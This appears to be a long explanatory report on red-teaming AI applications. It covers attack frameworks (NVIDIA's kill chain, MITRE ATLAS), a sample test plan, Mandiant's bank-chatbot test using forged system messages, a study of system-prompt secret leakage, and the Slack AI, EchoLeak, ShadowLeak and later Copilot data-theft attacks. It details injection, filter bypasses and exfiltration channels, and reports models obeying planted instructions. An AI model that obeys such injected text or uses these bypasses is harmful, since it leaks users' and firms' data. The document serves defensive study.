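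Microsoft concludes that testing the model alone won't find these chains, so teams have to test complete tasks. It gives frequencies only in words such as "very high", so the ranking is hard to check. The ranking also comes from agents that take actions, so approval may matter much less in an assistant that only answers questions.

### NVIDIA's AI kill chain

Microsoft's headings describe an attack as a whole, but a team also needs the order of events to decide what to test on which day. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides an attack into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact, with a loop for agents. Its example is an application that answers questions using internal documents and a public developer forum.

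During reconnaissance, the attacker learns how outside text reaches the model, which tools and software the application uses, and where its safeguards are. In the example, the attacker infers from public documentation that the document store contains valuable material behind access controls. The attacker then probes the application and finds that it also collects forum comments, and that its web page has a flaw that might let data out. Defenders can make this stage harder by removing technical details from error messages and watching for unusual queries.

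To poison the application, the attacker writes a forum post with an instruction in characters that human readers can't see. The control that should clean incoming text fails, and the application copies the post into its store with those characters intact.

The hijack happens when another user asks about the subject of the forum post. The search returns the post along with internal documents, and the model follows the post's instruction and prepares the documents for export. This works because the application puts public and confidential text into the same model input. NVIDIA recommends processing them in separate calls, so that the model has no confidential text in its input when it processes the post.

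The attacker doesn't need to do anything more to persist, because the post stays in the store and works again whenever somebody asks a related question. A log of the sources behind each answer would help defenders find and delete the post. In other applications, an injected instruction can remain in the assistant's memory of a user.

The data leaks when the user's browser loads the answer and sends a request containing the data to the attacker's server. Removing web addresses from answers would prevent many of these leaks. So would a content security policy, a browser setting that limits which servers a page may contact.

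NVIDIA's iterate/pivot loop applies to agents that plan their own next steps. An attacker can make a hijacked agent fetch new instructions on every cycle or plant text in other sources that colleagues use. The attack in NVIDIA's example doesn't reach this loop because the application follows a fixed sequence.

A test plan can use the stages of NVIDIA's attack chain to record where an attack failed. The search may never have returned the email, or the browser may have blocked the last request, and these failures call for different responses. The chain shows where to put controls, but NVIDIA gives no figures for how often each defence works, so it doesn't show which control to buy first. It also has no stage for avoiding detection, so a team imitating a state-backed attacker has to add one.

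### What MITRE ATLAS adds

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a much more detailed catalogue called ATLAS. The July 2026 release by MITRE (2026) has 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, and gives each technique a fixed identifier so that testers can refer to the same method by the same number. It includes entries for finding out which sources an application's retrieval covers, planting text in those sources, and sending data out through an image that the victim's browser loads.

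The evidence ratings are probably the most valuable part for adversary emulation. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three ratings. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Indirect injection, the retrieval techniques and the image channel are rated "Demonstrated", and exfiltration through an agent's tools is rated "Realized".

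That top rating covers any threat actor, including criminals, and the entry also includes malicious tools that steal data without an injection. So a planner can't cite it as evidence that states steal data with prompt injection. For the attack on Marta's assistant, the ratings agree with the public record, since every main step has worked in demonstrations and ATLAS lists none of them as seen in a real incident.

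MITRE has also begun turning the catalogue into tests that teams can run. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the initial scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, with code that lets a team choose which model to attack. In May 2026, MITRE was still planning a public release.

ATLAS doesn't replace ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. Bullwinkel and colleagues map their operations to both where they can, because an attacker may begin with ordinary phishing or a stolen account. The division between the two is also becoming less strict. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that October's version of ATT&CK added techniques focused on AI.

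### A defence supplier's document assistant

Suppose that a firm makes sonar housings for two navies. Its document assistant answers questions from project files and from the mail of whoever is asking. Ines, an engineer, is one of eleven people who can open a restricted folder of designs. The firm wants to know whether a state-backed group that can only send email could get those designs out. Its plan, based on Microsoft's headings, might look like this:

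| Heading | What the plan specifies |
|---|---|
| System | The live assistant, its search, the staff mailboxes it reads and the web page that displays its answers |
| Actor | A state-backed group that wants sonar designs and has an outside email account, but no staff account, malware or access to the building |
| Tactics and techniques | Research from public sources, a planted email, indirect injection and an outbound channel in the displayed answer, each with its ATLAS number |
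| Suspected weakness | Outside mail and restricted files can enter the same model input, and the web page may contact unapproved servers |
| Impact | Restricted design data leaves the firm |
| Time and attempts | Twelve weeks and at most 40 emails, with unlimited practice on a separate copy |
| Knowledge supplied | The project's name, two engineers' names and a few typical questions |
| Who knows | A control team of four, which doesn't include the monitoring team |

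The red team tries to steal canary data instead of real designs. Canary data are fake secrets that the firm plants so that it can detect any leak with certainty. In this test, they are three false drawings, each with a long random reference number that appears nowhere else. Because the drawings have to resemble real ones closely enough for the search to return them, the control team keeps a list of them so that nobody builds from them.

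The random numbers help the red team tell a real leak from text the model invented. Intrinsec describes a demonstration in which a tester persuaded a model to act as a support assistant and asked it for a sensitive system file. The model could produce realistic contents without having access to the file, and a careless red team might report them as a leak. But if one of the long random numbers arrives on the red team's server, the model can't have made it up.

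Two of the false drawings go into Ines's restricted folder, and the third goes into a folder that only the directors can open. If the third drawing's number leaks while an engineer is using the assistant, the firm has a fault in its permissions as well as an injection problem.

The firm writes down its success criterion before the first email is sent. The attack succeeds if a complete canary number reaches a server or mailbox that the red team controls within twelve weeks. It must start from an outside email and require nothing from staff beyond ordinary questions to the assistant. A number that appears only on Ines's screen doesn't count, since she already has access to the folder. If she has to click a link, the team records a lesser result.

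The team also records how far each failed attempt got, because this can help improve the next one. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) measured how many of the tool calls needed for an attack the agent had made, and used that measure to improve the next injection. In a simulated Slack workspace, their method succeeded in 77.1% of attempts, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automatic method. Their simulated attacker could place text only once before each run, a limit that the firm's forty-email test doesn't have.

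The attack on the firm has five steps: the assistant's index includes the email, the search returns it, the model follows its instructions, the canary number enters the answer, and the number leaves the firm. If most attempts reach the fourth step and are then stopped by the web page, the firm depends on a single control, which someone could later remove by accident when redesigning the page.

If nobody has asked a question that retrieves the email after six weeks, the control team can give the red team a leg-up by having an engineer who knows about the test ask one of the typical questions. The report must disclose this help, because a leak that follows it shows what the assistant does with the email, but not that the attacker could have got the email retrieved without help.

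The plan also needs stop rules. The team stops at once in any of these cases:

- text from a real design reaches the red team's server;
- somebody forwards a planted email outside the firm;
- the assistant begins to fail for ordinary users;
- the monitoring team finds signs of a real intruder.

To reduce the first risk, the receiving server keeps only canary numbers and shuts down automatically on the last day of the test. If an employee reports a suspicious email, the team records the report as a detection and continues the test. After reviewing the results, the firm deletes the planted emails and false drawings and clears them from the assistant's index and memory.

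As evidence, the red team logs the time and content of every email it sends. The firm records the model version, the question, the identifiers of the retrieved documents, any tool calls and the requests that leave the network. Intrinsec recommends keeping most of these records. It doesn't think companies necessarily need to store the raw text of prompts, but in this test the firm should store the full input and the full answer, including any hidden image address.

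Afterwards, the monitoring team reviews the same period. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance for defenders has them list, for each step of the attack, what they detected, the matching log entries and a timeline alongside the testers' own. The firm's team may find that the logs recorded the outgoing request but nobody had set an alert for it.

### Does it matter who sends the email?

A sceptic could say that the label "nation-state" adds little but drama. The model receives the same text whether a spy or a student wrote it, and if the web page refuses to load images from unknown servers, neither can steal data through them. Intrinsec partly supports this view. It finds that confident attribution of prompt injection and similar techniques to named groups remains limited, so it usually describes attackers by their access and capability. The label could also do harm if it leads testers towards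 exotic methods, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple ones often work as well.

A test result holds only for the conditions of the test, and the kind of attacker determines those conditions. Suppose a filter catches nearly every malicious email. A tester who sends one email will probably report that the assistant is safe, while a tester who sends forty over three months has a much better chance of getting one through. Both are testing the same weakness, but the firm would make different decisions after reading their reports.

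Some fixes also depend on the sender. The firm might keep mail from unknown addresses out of the assistant's search, which would stop the student. But a group that had taken over a supplier's mailbox would get past that rule, and a test that only sent mail from an unknown address would not reveal this.

Intrinsec's way of describing attackers fits this reply, because the plan has to specify the attacker's access and capability. "State-backed" is shorthand for a demanding set of test conditions, and a rich criminal gang with the same patience would call for the same test. Labeling a test "nation-state" doesn't make it more demanding if the testers sent five emails in two days from a free webmail account.

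## Mandiant's test of a bank chatbot

The attacker in the sonar firm's plan can only send email, so the red team has to plant an indirect injection and wait for an engineer to ask the right question. Anyone can message a public chatbot, so an attacker can use direct injection, read each reply and try again at once. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, tested a banking chatbot of this kind before its release. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes how the testers got the chatbot to change accounts without the authority to do so.

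### How the testers rewrote the conversation

A language model doesn't retain earlier messages, so some part of the application has to store the chat history and resend it with each new message. In the bank's chatbot, the customer's side of the application (the client) sent the history to the server as JSON, a plain-text format that anyone can edit.

The published account gives these steps:

1. The testers found an exposed API endpoint, an address at which the server accepts requests from other programs.
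2. The endpoint was open to SQL injection, which gave the testers remote control of the database server.
3. They intercepted the chat history on its way back to the server and added false messages labelled "system", the label for the developer's own instructions.
4. The model accepted the altered history as genuine and stopped following its real instructions.
5. The testers then made the unauthorised account changes.

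Daniels and Muneer don't say whether the false history depended on the SQL injection. It probably didn't, since people can use free tools to edit what their own browser sends. Daniels and Muneer also don't say which model the chatbot used, whose accounts the testers changed or how many attempts the attack took, though they describe it as relatively easy.

For data theft, the SQL injection was probably the worse of the two flaws, because someone who controls a bank's database server can copy its tables without using the chatbot. This chatbot was unreleased, though, so the database may have held only test records. *Why Securing the Prompt is Only the Beginning of AI Application Security* (matthewnichols, 2026), a short version for Google's user forum, describes the false messages but omits the SQL injection, a flaw that developers already know how to prevent completely.

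### Why a better model would not have helped

Ye and colleagues found that models often ignore role labels and identify the speaker by how the text sounds. The bank's chatbot had a different problem. Its server labeled the attacker's text as the developer's, so even a model that respected every label would have obeyed it.

The server trusted a record that the client kept, which is a common mistake and much older than language models. An online shop makes the same mistake if it stores each item's price in the customer's browser and charges whatever price the browser sends back. A customer could then change the price of a television to one cent. The shop's developers fix this by looking up the price on the server. This part of the chatbot's flaw also calls for a fix on the server, rather than training the model to be more suspicious.

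Daniels and Muneer recommend signing the conversation history with a method such as HMAC. The server uses a secret key to compute a short code from the history and sends both to the client. When the history comes back, the server recomputes the code and rejects the history if the two codes differ. A customer who edits the history can't produce a matching code without the key. They also recommend that the application drop any system message that comes from the user, since a customer has no legitimate reason to send one.

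Dropping system messages would not be enough, because the history also contains the chatbot's earlier replies. An attacker could add a false reply in which the chatbot confirms that it has checked the customer's identity. That reply would have no system label, so only the signature check would detect it. The signature should also cover the customer's session and the order of the messages, or an attacker could send back a genuine history from a different conversation. Keeping the history on the server is simpler, because the client then has nothing to edit. With any of these measures, a customer could still try to manipulate the chatbot through ordinary messages.

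Daniels and Muneer call this kind of tampering indirect prompt injection. Under NIST's definitions it is direct, because the attacker is the person querying the application. A company that relied on the "indirect" label might install a filter on incoming mail and retrieved documents, which the false messages would bypass.

### Chat logs, stored prompts and an approved website

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) covers the firm's 2025 tests of applications such as retail chatbots, invoicing software and agents that answer questions about service tickets. In many of its findings, as in the bank case, an ordinary software flaw did more damage because an AI application was connected to it.

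In one test, the team sent a chatbot a message containing a script, which is code that a browser can run. The chatbot cleaned the text before using it in its reply, but the application log kept the raw version. When the team asked the chatbot to summarise the log, the application loaded it into a headless browser, which is a browser that programs run without a window. The script then triggered requests from the company's own server, which gave the team access to other cloud resources that the application used. Security staff call this server-side request forgery, because the attacker gets a trusted server to make requests that the attacker couldn't make directly.

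The cleaning step failed because it covered the chat window but not the log. The model received a normal request for a summary. It didn't have to follow a malicious instruction, because the harmful text was meant for the browser.

*New Mandiant special report* (Tanya, 2026), a post by a Google employee, warns that just displaying such a log can have the same effect as summarising it. This complicates the post's advice that companies log AI inputs and outputs to detect attacks. The sonar firm in the earlier example stores every full input and answer during its test. Its investigators should read them in a viewer that shows everything as plain text, on a machine that cannot reach the firm's internal systems.

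Mandiant's testers also saved a prompt in another user's profile by changing a user ID. Every time the victim logged in, the application's AI agent emailed their private data to the testers. This method would suit a patient attacker because the testers needed the permission flaw only once. Even if the flaw had been closed afterwards, the prompt would have stayed in the profile until someone found and deleted it.

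The other results in the March report vary a good deal in seriousness:

- In several cases, testers used SQL injection through a chatbot feature, such as an order-number lookup, and retrieved records from the order system.
- A flaw in one agent's tool let them recover the API key that the agent used to query sensitive service tickets.
- They reached data that should have been available only from a company device.
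- A model followed text inside an image that the application displayed at a size of one pixel by one pixel, too small for a person to notice.
- The team asked an agent to list its tools and internal functions, as Microsoft's testers often did.

The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that companies have since moved from assistants that look things up to agents that carry out work, and it includes real break-ins involving coding assistants. One of its red-team tests shows how an agent's extra powers can be used to steal data. The target was an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories and the automated systems that build and release its software (Pogorelec, 2026, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*). The testers told the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for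 a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and pushed them to the testers' account.

GTG-1002 told Claude Code much the same story, though in Mandiant's test it happened to be true.

The company's systems could send data only to approved domains, which included GitHub. But GitHub hosts everyone's repositories under the same domain, so a domain rule can't distinguish the company's repositories from anyone else's. Allowing the assistant to push code only to the company's own account, with a token the company issued, would have blocked this theft whatever the testers told it. The attack also requires access to an internal assistant, so it suits an intruder who has already stolen a staff account.

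Mandiant sells these assessments and chooses which results to publish. It doesn't say how many applications it tested or how many had each flaw, so the findings show which flaws have occurred but not how common they are. Mandiant also sells conventional testing, so its message that ordinary security matters doesn't go against its interest.

### The Good AI Assessment Top 10

Mandiant bases its advice on its Good AI Assessment (GAIA) Top 10, which it sets out in the Google Cloud white paper *Secure development of generative AI applications*. The paper takes a risk-based approach to the model, the application around it and the infrastructure underneath. These three layers help a team work out where an attacker could get data out and who has to fix the weakness.

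The bank chatbot failed at the infrastructure, application and model layers. The infrastructure failure involved the database server. The application accepted an edited history, and the model then followed the false messages over its real instructions. A test of the model alone would have missed the infrastructure and application failures.

Companies also worry about the wrong parts of an AI application. The March report describes a company whose leaders asked their security team to prevent theft of the model and poisoning of its training data. But the application called another company's model over the internet, so they had no model or training data of their own to protect. In another case, Mandiant found that developers were storing chatbot conversations in the browser's history, where anyone with access to the user's computer could steal or alter them without attacking the server.

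### Eight in ten models gave up a secret

The bank's testers had to forge system messages, but an attacker can often get past a system prompt with ordinary user messages. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) measured this for one narrow case, a secret inside the system prompt.

The test covered all 363 text models listed on October 6, 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface. Each model received the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a human researcher. The agent could send only user messages, and the test software hid the code from it so that it couldn't cheat. A leak counted only if a reply contained the complete, exact code.

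The code leaked from 296 models, 50 did not reveal it, and 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio. The title's "eight in ten" includes those 17 in the total; without them, the share that leaked was about 86%. The DeepSeek model used for the attacks also leaked the code when it was the target.

Most of the leaks needed little ingenuity. Techniques prepared in advance accounted for 234 of them, and a single request for a translation was enough for 116 models, even though the system prompt specifically prohibited translation. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and got the code from 59 more models. The researcher then steered the agent through about 2,700 more conversations, but only one more model leaked it.

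Many of the models that didn't leak the code were recent ones from large developers, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Some older models from the same families did leak it, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Newer versions weren't always better, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 leaked the code even though the earlier GPT-5 had not.

A model counted as leaking if it revealed the code at least once, even if it had refused many times before. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues didn't repeat attempts systematically, so they can't say how often each model would leak. They also can't say which language works best. French accounted for 119 leaks, but the agent tried it first and tried other languages only on models that hadn't already leaked.

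The code was also meaningless, and a model might guard something labelled as a credit card number more carefully. On the other hand, the exact-match rule misses partial and disguised leaks. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was counted as keeping its code, but it leaked part of it and behaved in a way that might let an attacker work out the rest.

The figure doesn't measure the share of business applications that would leak, because the catalogue includes old models, models for role-play and several versions of the same product, and the test had no output filters, tools or company documents. But deployed chatbots can leak too. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs, chatbots that people build on OpenAI's platform, vulnerable to system-prompt extraction. Outsiders have also extracted the system prompts of more than 30 commercial AI products, including the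 coding tool Cursor, and published them on GitHub.

### What to keep out of a system prompt

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't put anything in a system prompt that they would mind the public reading. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives similar advice in its 2025 list for language models and adds that a system prompt shouldn't serve as a security control. This means keeping secrets and access checks out of the prompt.

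API keys are the easiest secrets to move out of the system prompt. A developer may put a key there so that the model can call another service, but the model only has to write the request, such as "look up ticket 512". Ordinary code can then add the key from a store the model can't read. The key should also have narrow permissions, since Mandiant's testers obtained one through a flaw in an agent's tool.

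Access checks are safer in code than in the system prompt. Suppose a bank's system prompt tells the chatbot to discuss only the logged-in customer's accounts. A false conversation history or a persuasive message may override that instruction. The bank can instead take the customer's identity from the login and have the code that fetches account data refuse any other account, whatever the model requests. An attacker might still get the chatbot to be rude or to promise a loan at 0%, but couldn't use it to read another customer's balance. For risky changes to the customer's own account, such as adding a new payee, the bank can ask for confirmation outside the chat.

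The system prompt can still set the chatbot's tone and describe the bank's products. It can also include an instruction not to reveal the prompt, which is easy to add and may deter a casual user. Fifty models in the study did not reveal the secret. But a bank can't tell from this whether its own model would resist a technique that the agent didn't try, and the bank may later replace that model with a cheaper one.

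Access checks in code work well against direct injection because the attacker is the user, so the server can compare each request with what that person is allowed to see. They protect Marta's office assistant much less, because an injected instruction runs with her permissions.

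## EchoLeak and the email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Slack AI, an assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, uses a company's messages to answer questions. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that a message in a public channel could make Slack AI leak data from a private one. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a developer who keeps an API key in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who has an account in the same Slack workspace, opens a public channel, invites nobody and posts an instruction there.

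When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search returns the attacker's message along with the private one, because Slack AI searches every public channel, including those the user has never joined. The model follows the instruction and answers with a false error message and a link for logging in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server without the attacker needing to see the private channel.

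Slack AI should cite every message it uses in an answer, but in this demonstration it cited only the developer's own message. In a second demonstration, which aimed to show the victim a phishing link, it did cite the attacker's channel. An investigator therefore couldn't rely on the citations to find the source of an attack.

PromptArmor reported the problem on August 14. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that letting all members search public channels was "intended behavior". This was true but did not address the cause of the harm, which was the model following instructions in a public message while a private message was in the same input. PromptArmor published on August 20, and Slack deployed a patch that day. Slack (2024) said the attack worked only in "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer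 data.

SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* treats the attacker as a rogue colleague, because the attack needed an account in the workspace as well as a click. A state-backed group could steal such an account and use the attack to get into channels that the account's owner can't open. After August 14, when Slack AI began to read uploaded files, an outsider might not have needed an account, since an employee could upload a document containing a hidden instruction. PromptArmor thought this was very likely to work but had finished testing by then.

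### The discovery of EchoLeak

Attackers needed no account to exploit EchoLeak, and victims did not have to click anything. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot works internally and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found related problems in May. It completed the fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on June 11. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the fix took unusually long, partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about this kind of flaw.

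The flaw is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GCVE (2025), a database that reproduces the entry, lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from NIST. Both judged that the attack was simple, required no action by the victim and no account, and seriously exposed confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the harm could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

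The attack works only if the victim at some point asks Copilot a question, according to *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025) based on public information. It still counts as zero-click because the victim never has to interact with the email. Some press reports made the attack sound more automatic than it was. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), for example, says that Copilot's automated processing was enough to trigger it.

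### From the inbox to the attacker's server

If an attacker had sent such an email to Marta, the buyer at the pump company, in early 2025, it would have had to get past several controls. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains for Aim Labs why those controls failed.

The company's mail filter is meant to block spam and malware. This email looked like ordinary business text, had no malicious attachment, and could come from any address, so the filter was unlikely to stop it.

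Some days later, Marta asks Copilot how parental leave works. The search returns the email because it appears to be about parental leave, and the access permissions allow it because Marta may read her own mail. The search and the permissions both work as intended, but no control separates text from outside the company from internal files, so Copilot puts the email and the internal files into the same input.

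Microsoft also had a classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions and block them before they reached Copilot's main model. Aim got past it by wording the instructions as a request to the human recipient, with no mention of Copilot or AI. Companies receive many genuine emails that ask an employee to gather information, and a classifier strict enough to block this one would probably block many of those too. Ravia adds that developers have few good examples of real injections to train such classifiers on.

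Microsoft calls this kind of control probabilistic, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee to stop it. Microsoft prefers deterministic controls, which use fixed rules to block a particular attack every time. Copilot's link filter used such a rule to remove links to outside websites from an answer before the user could see them. However, Copilot's answers use Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text that has more than one way to write a link. The filter removed links written in the common form but missed those in a rarer one. It also missed images written in the rarer form, which made the attack much worse, because Marta would have had to click a link but her browser would load an image automatically.

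The browser's content security policy allowed images only from approved servers, so it blocked direct requests to the attacker's server. But the approved list had about 30 entries, some of which covered whole groups of Microsoft addresses, and Aim searched these for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint feature would do so if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, while a Teams service would do it for anyone. Marta's browser would therefore contact Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams would contact the attacker's server. Mandiant's testers used GitHub in a similar way.

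The request from Teams sent the attacker the image's address, which contained the stolen data. Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have exposed the email. But the email also included an instruction never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not name it as a source.

### What the attack could reach

Cybersecurity Dive describes the exposed data as potentially everything Copilot could access, including Teams conversations and files in OneDrive and SharePoint. Ravia describes it more narrowly as anything in the model's input, such as the conversation so far, the files Copilot had fetched, and names loaded in advance. The difference matters to an attacker who wants a particular document. For a question about parental leave, Copilot mostly retrieves leave policies, so the supplier's prices would probably leak only if Marta had discussed them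 earlier in the same conversation. To steal the prices reliably, the attacker would need Copilot to retrieve the malicious email when she asked about the supplier.

Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk. Ravia knows of no setting that an administrator could have changed to prevent the attack, but a company could have limited the damage. Microsoft lets customers label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them.

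Reddy and Gujral argue that a stricter content security policy would have stopped the final request in the chain. They also argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot had been designed never to use mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. This could make the assistant less useful, since Marta may need information from a new supplier's first email. Reddy and Gujral worked from published accounts and ran no experiments, so their ranking of defences is untested.

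A browser policy can't help when the AI service itself makes the outside request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox, put it in a web address, and visit that address. Because the request came from the service, the victim's browser and the company's monitoring might show no trace of it. The researchers who found ShadowLeak reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

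### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia calls the weakness behind EchoLeak an "LLM (large language model) scope violation". It occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files for it. This is another example of David C's confused deputy.

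*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* is Willison's short commentary on Ravia's post. He doesn't think the pattern is new or needs its own term, since he had already seen the same kind of theft in a dozen products.

Earlier cases support him. The Slack AI attack fits Ravia's definition, and PromptArmor published it ten months before EchoLeak became public. Leaks through images are older still. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* mentions that Microsoft had fixed such a leak in Bing Chat and Anthropic had fixed one in Claude, while OpenAI had declined to fix the one in ChatGPT. Reddy and Gujral therefore exaggerate when they call attacks before EchoLeak largely theoretical.

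Ravia argues that a narrower term like this one can lead to a better defence. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of an area of memory. Ravia thinks that naming one type, stack overflow, was important to developing a specific protection against it. Similarly, a filter might check whether outside text is directing the use of inside data, instead of whether an email sounds malicious. Such a filter could catch the EchoLeak email despite its harmless wording.

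But people often want outside text to direct how inside data is used. If the supplier in Rotterdam asks Marta to check some dates against the contract, she may tell Copilot to deal with the email. Under Ravia's definition, this is acceptable if she has explicitly consented, but a filter would have to work out how much she meant to allow. Aim also sold protection against scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to promote the term.

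The term may be useful to designers, but the weakness it names is at least as old as the Slack AI attack. EchoLeak was new mainly in its combination of features. An outsider who could only send email got past four safeguards in a widely used product without the victim having to click anything.

### Were any customers affected?

Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and a spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the flaw so that it "could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Aim knew of no victims either. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the flaw's public record.

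Microsoft didn't explain in its statement how it had checked. It could probably check more easily than most victims of prompt injection, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. If Teams logged the outside addresses it fetched, Microsoft could have searched those logs for signs of theft, but only as far back as they went. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak was "weaponized" to steal data from a live product, but they report no evidence of attacks outside Aim's research. Microsoft also promised additional defences, though researchers later found other ways to make Copilot leak data.

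### Would Copilot retrieve the email?

An attacker usually doesn't know what Marta will ask. Ravia says Copilot would fairly rarely retrieve an email based on guesses about her questions, so Aim wrote a very long one. Search systems often cut long documents into passages and compare each passage with the question separately. Aim's email had sections on new employees, leave and other staff matters, so many questions could match some part of it, and each section contained the same malicious instructions. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't report how often.

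In January 2026, Chang and colleagues published the study in which ordinary questions never retrieved planted text unless the researchers had tuned the text, which seems to contradict Aim's result. The study's collections ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and covered subjects such as finance and medicine. The researchers took 100 questions from each collection, planted one malicious text per question, and counted a success if the search placed that text among the top five results.

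Each tuned text had two parts: the malicious instruction and a short string of tokens whose only purpose was to get the text retrieved. The search compared the vectors (lists of numbers) that an embedding model produced from the question and the documents. Its measure was cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (question vector · document vector) / (length of question vector × length of document vector)

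To find a good string, a program generated thousands of random ones, kept those that gave the highest similarity to the question, and generated more like them over 30 rounds. The program only had to submit text to the embedding model and receive vectors, a service several companies sell, so it didn't need access to the model's internals.

Strings of five to ten tokens gave nearly perfect retrieval in seven of the eleven collections. Two of the others needed about 15 tokens to get above roughly 80%. Success depended on how closely the genuine documents already matched the question, so a company with good internal documents on a subject may be somewhat harder to attack through questions about it. The size of the collection made no visible difference, and larger or newer embedding models were no safer.

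The same study helps explain Aim's success. Chang and colleagues built a test mailbox from real emails of the energy company Enron and had a model write ten questions that the mailbox's owner might ask. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, putting the expected question in front of the malicious text got that text retrieved every time in four of five tests and 56% of the time in the fifth. The texts that the search never returned had not been written to match the question, whereas Aim's email had a section for each of many likely topics.

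Retrieving the email didn't guarantee that the attack would work. The 80% success rate for stealing login keys came from a test in which several GPT-4o agents shared the task. When a single GPT-4o agent did all the work, the search still returned the tuned email every time, but the agent ran the malicious code in only 2 to 4% of trials. Chang and colleagues suggest that dividing the work helped the attack because the agent that runs the code receives it from another agent without the email, and so has less evidence that the code is malicious.

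The attacker in the study can't see the company's other documents and must know or guess both the question and the embedding model. Rephrasing the questions reduced retrieval by less than 10% in most collections, and tuning the attacker's text to several phrasings at once restored it. Guessing the wrong embedding model can weaken the attack more. Strings tuned on one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, although strings tuned on OpenAI's worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

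Chang and colleagues didn't test hybrid search, which also matches keywords, or reranking, in which another model re-sorts the results. Either might keep out some planted text. Microsoft hasn't published the details of Copilot's search, and Aim developed its email without knowing which embedding model Copilot used, so the study's retrieval rates can't show how often Copilot would have returned an email tuned this way.

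## Microsoft 365 Copilot after the EchoLeak fix

Microsoft completed its fix for EchoLeak in May 2025. During 2026, four security companies published five more attacks that each made a Microsoft Copilot product leak data, and Microsoft has fixed those too. All five are researchers' demonstrations, and together they amount to a long outside test of Microsoft's defences.

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products. Varonis found SearchLeak in the enterprise search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant. Rubrik's ChatMate and Cato's ReLeak affected the same assistant. PromptArmor attacked Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks in Microsoft 365. Varonis's other attack, CoSnitch, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant, so it threatens a company mainly if staff use that product with accounts that hold work data.

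| Attack | Entry point | What the victim did | Data within reach | Outbound channel | Control that failed | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak | A link to a real Microsoft page | Clicked the link | Mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | An image request that Bing passed on | Clean-up of answers; list of approved image servers | Early June |
| ChatMate | A Word document with hidden text | Uploaded it for an ordinary task | Mail, calendar, files | A connection from the server under the sandbox | Safety check on code; sandbox | Mid-March or June (accounts differ) |
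| CoSnitch | A link, or a web page | Clicked the link, or asked for a summary of the page | Connected mail, files and calendar; chat history | A web address that Copilot fetched | User's confirmation of a prompt; protection of the memory | August 18 |
| Cowork bypass | An add-on from the web | Installed and used the add-on | Outlook, Teams, SharePoint, plugins, chat history | A connection from the sandbox | Sandbox's network block | August 19 |
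| ReLeak (code) | An email | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Whatever the user could open | A connection from the sandbox | Injection filter; sandbox's network block | September 17 |
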